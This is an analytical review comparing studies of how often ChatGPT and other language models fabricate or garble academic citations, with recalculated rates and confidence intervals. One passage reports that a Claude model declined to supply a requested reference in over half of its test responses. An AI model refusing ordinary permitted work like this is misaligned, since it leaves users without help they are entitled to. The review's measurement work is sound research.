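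| Books | 18 of 78 | 23% | 10 of 126 | 8% |
| Chapters | 7 of 10 | 70% | 16 of 23 | 70% |
| Websites | 3 of 6 | 50% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| All | 121 of 222 | 55% | 74 of 414 | 18% |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the fabrication rate fell most for articles and didn't fall at all for chapters. Chapters make up only 6% of GPT-4's citations but 22% of its fabrications. However, 33 chapter citations are too few for a reliable rate, and chapters are the hardest type of work to search for.

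Even among the real citations, 43% of GPT-3.5's 101 and 24% of GPT-4's 340 have at least one substantive error.

| Wrong detail | Among real | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, issue or pages | Articles and chapters | 34% | 13% |
| Date | All works | 22% | 16% |
| Journal | Articles | 14% | 4% |
| Author | All works | 14% | 6% |
| Publisher or organisation | Books, chapters and websites | 9% | 3% |
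| Title | All works | 6% | 3% |

The numbers in citations are the details most often wrong. Walters and Wilder suggest that ChatGPT confuses a paper's different dates, such as those of the preprint and the official publication, and they note that Google Scholar has had similar problems. Some of the GPT-3.5 percentages are based on very few works. For example, GPT-3.5 cited only 35 real articles, so the 14% with the wrong journal amounts to five articles.

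### Four calculations from the published figures

None of the following calculations is in the article, but they need only its published figures and one assumption, in the last of them.

If any citation with a substantive error counts as a failure, about 43 of GPT-3.5's real citations and 82 of GPT-4's are added to the fabricated ones, and the failure rates rise to 74% (164 of 222) and 38% (156 of 414). GPT-4's rate is then half of GPT-3.5's instead of a third. Both definitions are valid. The original rates are more useful to a reader who wants to find the cited works, and the higher ones to an author who wants to paste the bibliography into a manuscript. Kim and colleagues' relabelling falls in between, since they counted only some of these errors as hallucinations.

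Fabrications per paper fell only from 2.9 with GPT-3.5 to 1.8 with GPT-4, because GPT-4 cites more works. If GPT-4 had cited as few works as GPT-3.5, its fabrication rate would have produced about 0.9 per paper. The average GPT-3.5 paper has 3.9 citations that are either fabricated or contain errors, and the average GPT-4 paper has 3.7, so someone correcting the bibliography has nearly as much to fix. GPT-4 does provide many more correct citations, about 6.1 per paper instead of 1.4.

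Perhaps GPT-4 only looks better because it cites a different mix of works. The third calculation tests this by applying GPT-3.5's rate for each type to GPT-4's citations:

(0.73 × 255 + 0.23 × 126 + 0.70 × 23 + 0.50 × 10) / 414 ≈ 57%

That is slightly worse than GPT-3.5's actual 55%, so the mix explains none of the improvement.

To account for chance, a simple 95% interval for a fabrication rate *p* among *n* citations is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives about 48–61% for GPT-3.5 and 14–22% for GPT-4. This formula treats citations as independent, but those in the same generated paper share a topic and a single run of the model.

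Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of citations per paper and ρ measures how alike citations from the same paper are. ρ is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the citations in each paper are either all real or all fabricated. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
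| Citations per paper (*m*) | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| Simple interval | 48–61% | 14–22% |
| Design effect if ρ = 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Interval if ρ = 0.2 | 46–63% | 12–24% |
| Interval if ρ = 1 | 39–70% | 6–29% |

The value of 0.2 is an assumption, but the intervals do not overlap even in the extreme case. They do not account for mistakes in the checking or the effect of using a different prompt.

### The closest repetition

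The closest repeat of the study is *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, by Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025). In June 2025 they had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, write six literature reviews on three mental disorders. They modelled their prompts on Walters and Wilder's and used nearly the same search procedure and near-match rule.

Of the 176 citations, 35 (19.9%) were fabricated. Each disorder got a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments.

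| Disorder | General: fabricated | Specialised: fabricated | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

Differences in topics, tasks and methods severely limit the comparison between 19.9% and GPT-4's 18%, so the similar figures don't show that nothing had changed in two years. Linardon and colleagues found no clear evidence of lower hallucination rates, but they also caution that these differences limit such comparisons.

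The task was harder. The prompt asked for at least 20 peer-reviewed sources, preferably from the last ten years, whereas Walters and Wilder asked for five of any date and allowed books. The length of the list can make a large difference to fabrication. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on cardiology topics, ChatGPT-5 fabricated nothing in lists of up to ten references, but in longer lists it fabricated ten, all of them after the 11th reference.

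The topics were also narrower. The overview of depression is probably the most like a first-year composition paper, and only one of its 35 citations was fabricated. Comparing that 3% with GPT-4's 18% would suggest a big improvement, but that conclusion would be equally unwise because it would rest on a single text.

Six reviews are a very small sample. A standard analysis-of-variance estimate from them gives a ρ of about 0.12, so the 0.2 assumed above looks reasonable. But with 29 citations per review, even a ρ of 0.12 widens the 95% interval around 19.9% to roughly 8–32%. The difference between the disorders is also less certain than it looks, because the reported *P* value of .001 was calculated as if all 176 citations were independent, when there were only two reviews per disorder.

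Linardon and colleagues may also have applied the near-match rule differently. They found wrong titles in 15.6% of the real citations, compared with 3% for GPT-4 in 2023. Either GPT-4o got more titles wrong or the checkers accepted more title errors. If they had counted all 22 of those citations as fabricated, the fabrication rate would have been 32%.

Error rates in real citations are also hard to compare. Linardon and colleagues found errors in 64 of 141 real citations (45.4%), but they counted wrong DOIs, which were the most common error and which Walters and Wilder don't list among their substantive errors. Their discussion section also mistakenly gives 77, the number of error-free citations, as the number with errors. This probably explains why the article concludes that nearly two-thirds of all citations were fabricated or inaccurate, when the correct share is 56%.

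Finally, ChatGPT could search the web by June 2025, and Linardon and colleagues don't say whether it did so for these reviews.

### Two tests from 2026

Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, turned 70 recommendations from orthopaedic guidelines into questions and requested references with each answer. Five medical students each asked the paid version of ChatGPT all 70 questions. Of the 2,736 references it gave, 195 (7.1%) were fabricated, and the median answer contained no fabricated references.

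ChatGPT could search the web automatically in this test, and the researchers neither controlled nor recorded when it did. The 7.1% therefore describes the product as people use it, with an unknown amount of searching, and can't show how accurately GPT-5 cites the literature without searching.

The definition of fabrication also differs, which could raise or lower the rate. Bernstein and colleagues counted any study not indexed in PubMed as fabricated, even if it exists. But they also found wrong titles in 31% of references, some of them blends of two similar studies, and Walters and Wilder might have called some of those fabricated. Counting references with any error, 51% of ChatGPT-5's were faulty, compared with 38% of GPT-4's in 2023. However, Bernstein and colleagues counted a wrong PubMed number as an error, and 37% of the references had one.

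The second test gave a far higher rate. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it. The researchers used the models through programming interfaces, without web search. Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%, with a 95% interval of 29.2–41.8%.

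Filling a particular gap is harder than choosing sources freely for an essay on Stonehenge, because a model that writes a whole review can cite the works it can reproduce most accurately and write the text to suit them. Also, 50 of the 69 gaps originally held a fabricated reference, so some of them may have no real paper that fits well.

Topaz and colleagues' program counted a reference as fabricated if no indexed paper had a title at least 0.90 similar, as measured by a standard Python function. Replacing "ritual" with "ceremony" in the title of the invented Stonehenge article gives a similarity of about 0.89, so the program would have counted that citation as fabricated, while Walters and Wilder would presumably have called it real. But wrong authors alone couldn't make a reference count as fabricated. Among the references that led to a real paper through a working identifier, only 52%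 had the right author list. In the rest, the model usually named the first author correctly and made up the others.

Some models also refused to answer, which complicates the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time. When it did give a reference, the reference was fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and had a fabrication rate of 13.0%. Walters and Wilder calculated their rates from citations alone, so 21.3% is the better figure for a rough comparison with theirs.

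Topaz and colleagues did allow for clustering by recalculating the rate for thousands of random resamples of the 69 passages. Their interval around 55.4% was about eight times as wide as the one the simple formula gives. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.19, although this ρ is for responses to the same passage, not entries in the same bibliography.

Web search probably explains part of the gap between 7% and 35%. The two tests also used different models, tasks and definitions, so the size of its effect is unknown.

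### Running the same prompts again

Whether fabrication seems to have risen or fallen since Walters and Wilder's study depends on which of their rates is used for comparison. *Assessing the performance of 8 AI chatbots in bibliographic reference retrieval* (2025), for example, describes ChatGPT's 38% as a notable reduction from their 55%. But the 55% is for GPT-3.5. Walters and Wilder also reported 18% for GPT-4, and 38% is more than double that. Giving the old prompts to the new model is a better way to measure change.

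The economists Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024), in *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, wrote prompts for every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature*'s classification of economics and ran them on GPT-3.5 in 2023. More than 30% of the works it cited didn't exist. Several months later they ran the same prompts on GPT-4, and the rate was still over 20%. Buchanan reported in *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations* that the rate was 43% for the narrowest topics. Buchanan expected developers to solve the problem quickly because the errors are so easy to catch.

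In April 2025 the team ran the prompts again, this time on GPT-4o with web search. At least a third of the references were not real, according to *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs*. The model also drew on sources such as the website Investopedia, although the prompt asked for published papers.

Even this repetition changed both the model and its access to the web. To separate the two effects, the team would have had to run GPT-4o without search as well. One reader objected on X that the team had tested only GPT-4o, which the reader considered too weak to bother with. *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025) replies by predicting that people will increasingly blame such errors on users who chose the wrong model, prompt or task. That may be right, but the result still doesn't show what a stronger model would have done.

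Other tests with fixed prompts don't show steady progress either. Naser found that the rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two versions of Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model. With the looser matching cut-off, OpenAI's improvement shrinks from 34 percentage points to 7. Naser also writes that the 34-point drop is larger in absolute terms than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which was actually 37 points.

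Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* Early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 regressed by a statistically significant amount, fabricating 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document, so, as with GPT-4 in 2023, a document can contain more fabrications than the low rate per citation suggests.

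Nobody appears to have rerun Walters and Wilder's 42 topics on a newer model. A rerun would be fairly easy, because the prompt and all the topics are public. At GPT-4's average of ten citations per paper, testing one new model would mean looking up about 400 works. It would be worth running each topic several times, with and without search, and having a second person judge the near-matches.
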